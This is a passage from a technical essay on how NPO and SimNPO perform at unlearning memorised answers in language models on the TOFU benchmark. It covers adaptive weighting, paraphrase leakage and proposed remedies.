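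NPO has a different problem with such a pair, because it slows down after the same drop in log-probability for both answers. Judging by the TOFU run of Zhao and colleagues, a memorised 20-token answer should lose about 47 nats, and at β = 0.1 its weight is close to zero by then. An answer the model never learned should lose almost nothing, but its weight also starts at 1 and doesn't fall to 0.1 until the answer has lost 29 nats.

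Fan and colleagues tested such a mixture. They split Forget05 in half, fine-tuned the original model on the retain set and only one half, and then unlearned both halves.

| Measure | Before unlearning | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, trained half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, untrained half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

NPO failed on the half that the model had learned, and it also lost a lot of utility. This result is much better supported than the one on length. With 100 questions, a forget quality that rounds to 0.00 means a gap of at least about 0.24 between the distributions.

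The table lists a forget quality of only 0.01 on the second half before any unlearning. This is strange because neither the original nor the retrained model had trained on that half, so the two should behave much alike there. If both halves contained questions about the same authors, training on one half would have taught the model something about the other, and calling the second half "untrained" would be an overstatement.

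The Markov chains avoid that difficulty because the two forget groups use different states. In a second version, all sequences had the same length and the original model was not trained on one of the groups. When both methods harmed the retain predictions equally, NPO left a larger gap between the two groups than SimNPO did.

Both experiments are consistent with equal drops on examples that needed drops of different sizes, so they don't show that W was smaller on the memorised data. A forget set with half its examples missing from training is also an extreme case, but a real deletion request may well include some documents that the model barely learned and others that it can recite.

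SimNPO handles the mixture better because its weight depends on how likely the answer is now. Its loss is

L_SimNPO(θ) = −(2/β) · mean over the forget set of log σ(−(β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x))

At β = 2.5, an answer with a loss of 0.13 nats per token starts with about 220 times the weight of an equally long answer with a loss of 2.5. (The full version subtracts a margin γ inside the sigmoid, but larger margins lowered utility, and Fan and colleagues set γ to zero by default.)

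### A weight that fades too soon

In their study of evaluation methods, Wang and colleagues tracked the mean of the adaptive weight W during NPO on Forget05 with Llama-2-7B. It fell to almost zero shortly after the first epoch, and neither the loss nor the extraction strength changed much over the rest of the five-epoch run. They conclude that W acts as early stopping and can leave forgetting incomplete.

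They report extraction strength on the forget set as evidence of what remains. It was 0.09 after NPO, compared with 0.77 before unlearning and 0.00 after gradient ascent. On Forget10, the score after NPO was 0.16. For a 20-token answer, 0.09 means roughly that the model can supply the last two tokens when given the first eighteen. A model that never saw the answer could sometimes do that too, by guessing how the sentence ends. But the score is an average, so it can hide a few answers the model still recites in full.

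Whether 0.09 counts as incomplete depends on the goal. In their paper on gradients, Wang and colleagues say openly that they want to erase as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, rather than to match a model trained without it. By that standard any score above zero is a shortfall. By the standard of the retrained model, NPO can even go too far, as it did in the comparison by Dorna and colleagues. (Whether someone could recover the suppressed knowledge with further training or clever prompts is a separate test.)

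The criticisms that the weight W stays near 1 and that it drops to 0 apply to successive stages of training. While the learning rate warms up, the model hardly changes and W stays high. Once the steps reach full size, the log-likelihoods fall quickly and W drops to 0 within a few more steps. Most of the forgetting has to happen in that short window. With a retain loss, the remaining epochs then mostly train the model on the retain set.

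Changing β can't fix both problems, since a smaller β lengthens the phase that resembles gradient ascent, while a larger β makes W fade after a smaller drop in the answer's probability and so leaves more of the answer intact. A larger λ in the first epoch, or a longer warm-up, would address the early damage without making W fade sooner.

The best defence of W as a way to divide effort comes from the gradient paper. Wang and colleagues computed their gradient dot products separately for each forget example, without W, at steps 5, 10 and 15, then sorted the examples by weight. Examples with large weights tended to have almost no effect on the retained data. NPO therefore tends to give more weight to examples that do little harm when unlearned, which would help explain why it preserves the model better than gradient ascent.

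The weight's sorting of examples is far from perfect. The examples with large weights also contributed less to forgetting. Some examples got small weights even though they would have removed a lot of knowledge with little harm to the retained data, and many with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 did notable harm to that data.

I suspect gradient size explains much of this pattern. An answer that training has barely affected still has a W near 1, and because its tokens are still likely, its gradient is small. Both dot products are then close to zero, whether or not the example is related to the retain set. The formula for W contains no retain data, so W does not directly measure whether an example is harmless.

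### Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so when NPO lowers the probability of the forget answer, the total probability of the other answers rises. Neither the loss nor W specifies how that increase is divided among them. W rescales each example's gradient, and that gradient raises the alternatives in proportion to the probability they already have, as in the toy classifier.

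Suppose the first token of the memorised answer is the author's name, and the model gives it a probability of 0.90, "She" 0.08 and all other tokens together 0.02. An update then pushes "She" up four times as hard as those other tokens combined. Once the model begins with "She", the context is one that the forget set doesn't contain. The loss lowers the probability of the answer's later tokens only when they follow the original wording, so the model can still state the fact in a new sentence.

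*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama-3.2-1B after NPO on Forget10. The original answer said that an invented author typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. The unlearned model replied "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the reply was only 0.20, so the unlearning looked successful by both measures.

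English is an easy guess, and a model that never read about this author might give the same reply, so the broader comparison is more convincing. Li and colleagues sampled varied answers from the original model and divided them into fifths by likelihood. Another language model rated how close each answer was in meaning to the true one. Answers in the most likely fifth were the closest. The NPO model's replies scored only slightly lower than those and higher than the middle fifth, while the retrained model's replies were much less similar to the true answer.

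They also tracked the log-probabilities of these bands during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most likely alternatives became more probable as the original answer became less probable. This pattern later disappeared under gradient ascent as the model collapsed, but it persisted under NPO because the updates had become small by then. The shrinking updates that protect the model from collapse therefore also keep the paraphrases likely.

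Even before unlearning, the model may give the exact wording of an answer only a small share of the probability. If each token in a 20-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.12, so the model would word its reply differently in 88 percent of samples. R tracks only the exact wording, so it can fall by 30 nats, lowering W to 0.1, while the paraphrases become more likely.

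NPO's updates seem to move the model in a consistent direction. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) defined endpoints as the answers that a model gave to held-out prompts at the end of training. At earlier checkpoints, they computed the dot product of the NPO gradient and the gradient of the ordinary loss on these endpoints. A positive value predicts that the next update will make the endpoints more likely.

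This test used Forget05 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and ran for 70 steps with a checkpoint every ten. The values were positive at the checkpoints for both models. The paper presents this as evidence that NPO moves towards a stable implicit target, although nobody has specified one.

Some of this is expected, because if the final answers were unlikely at the start and likely at the end, the updates must have favoured them on balance. But a positive value at each checkpoint isn't guaranteed. Wang and colleagues found values close to zero and slightly negative for PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The result also leaves open whether the target is a good one, since a steady drift towards paraphrases of the forgotten answer would give positive values too.

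NPO can also shift probability to text that doesn't answer the question. For example, Fan and colleagues observed repeated sentences and stray German words on Forget05. In one reply, the NPO model invented an award for an author and then added, after the German word for "note", that the award was fictitious. In another, it gave the parents two wrong professions, as it should, but then added a remark about how hard it is to tell professionals apart. These replies no longer contain the forgotten facts, but the retrained model wouldn't write replies like these.

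Fan and colleagues also list two NPO replies as failures to forget, but both are harder to judge than the paper suggests. The original answers stated that no information was publicly available about an author's age when he began writing, or about his next book. The NPO model gave much the same answers. It may have retained the originals, but a model that had forgotten them might also produce such replies.

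### Which fault each remedy addresses

Length normalisation in SimNPO makes the sigmoid part of the weight depend on the average probability per token, so a long answer no longer loses weight just for being long. SimNPO also drops the reference model, which lets an answer that was never memorised start with a small weight. However, it may forget less. When Li and colleagues compared the methods on Forget10 with Llama-3.2-1B, SimNPO kept more utility than NPO (0.70 against 0.58) but scored lower on forgetting (0.35 against 0.58). Token-level weights, as in Wang and colleagues' TNPO, address the premature fading within an answer. Their later variant, WTNPO, also multiplies each token's weight by a power of its current probability to curb the late damage that TNPO can do at small β, but both had lower forget quality than NPO on Forget05 with Llama-2-7B. None of these changes controls where the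 removed probability goes. Li and colleagues address this by penalising the model's own most likely tokens or answers along with the original answer, which also lowered the probability of the paraphrases.
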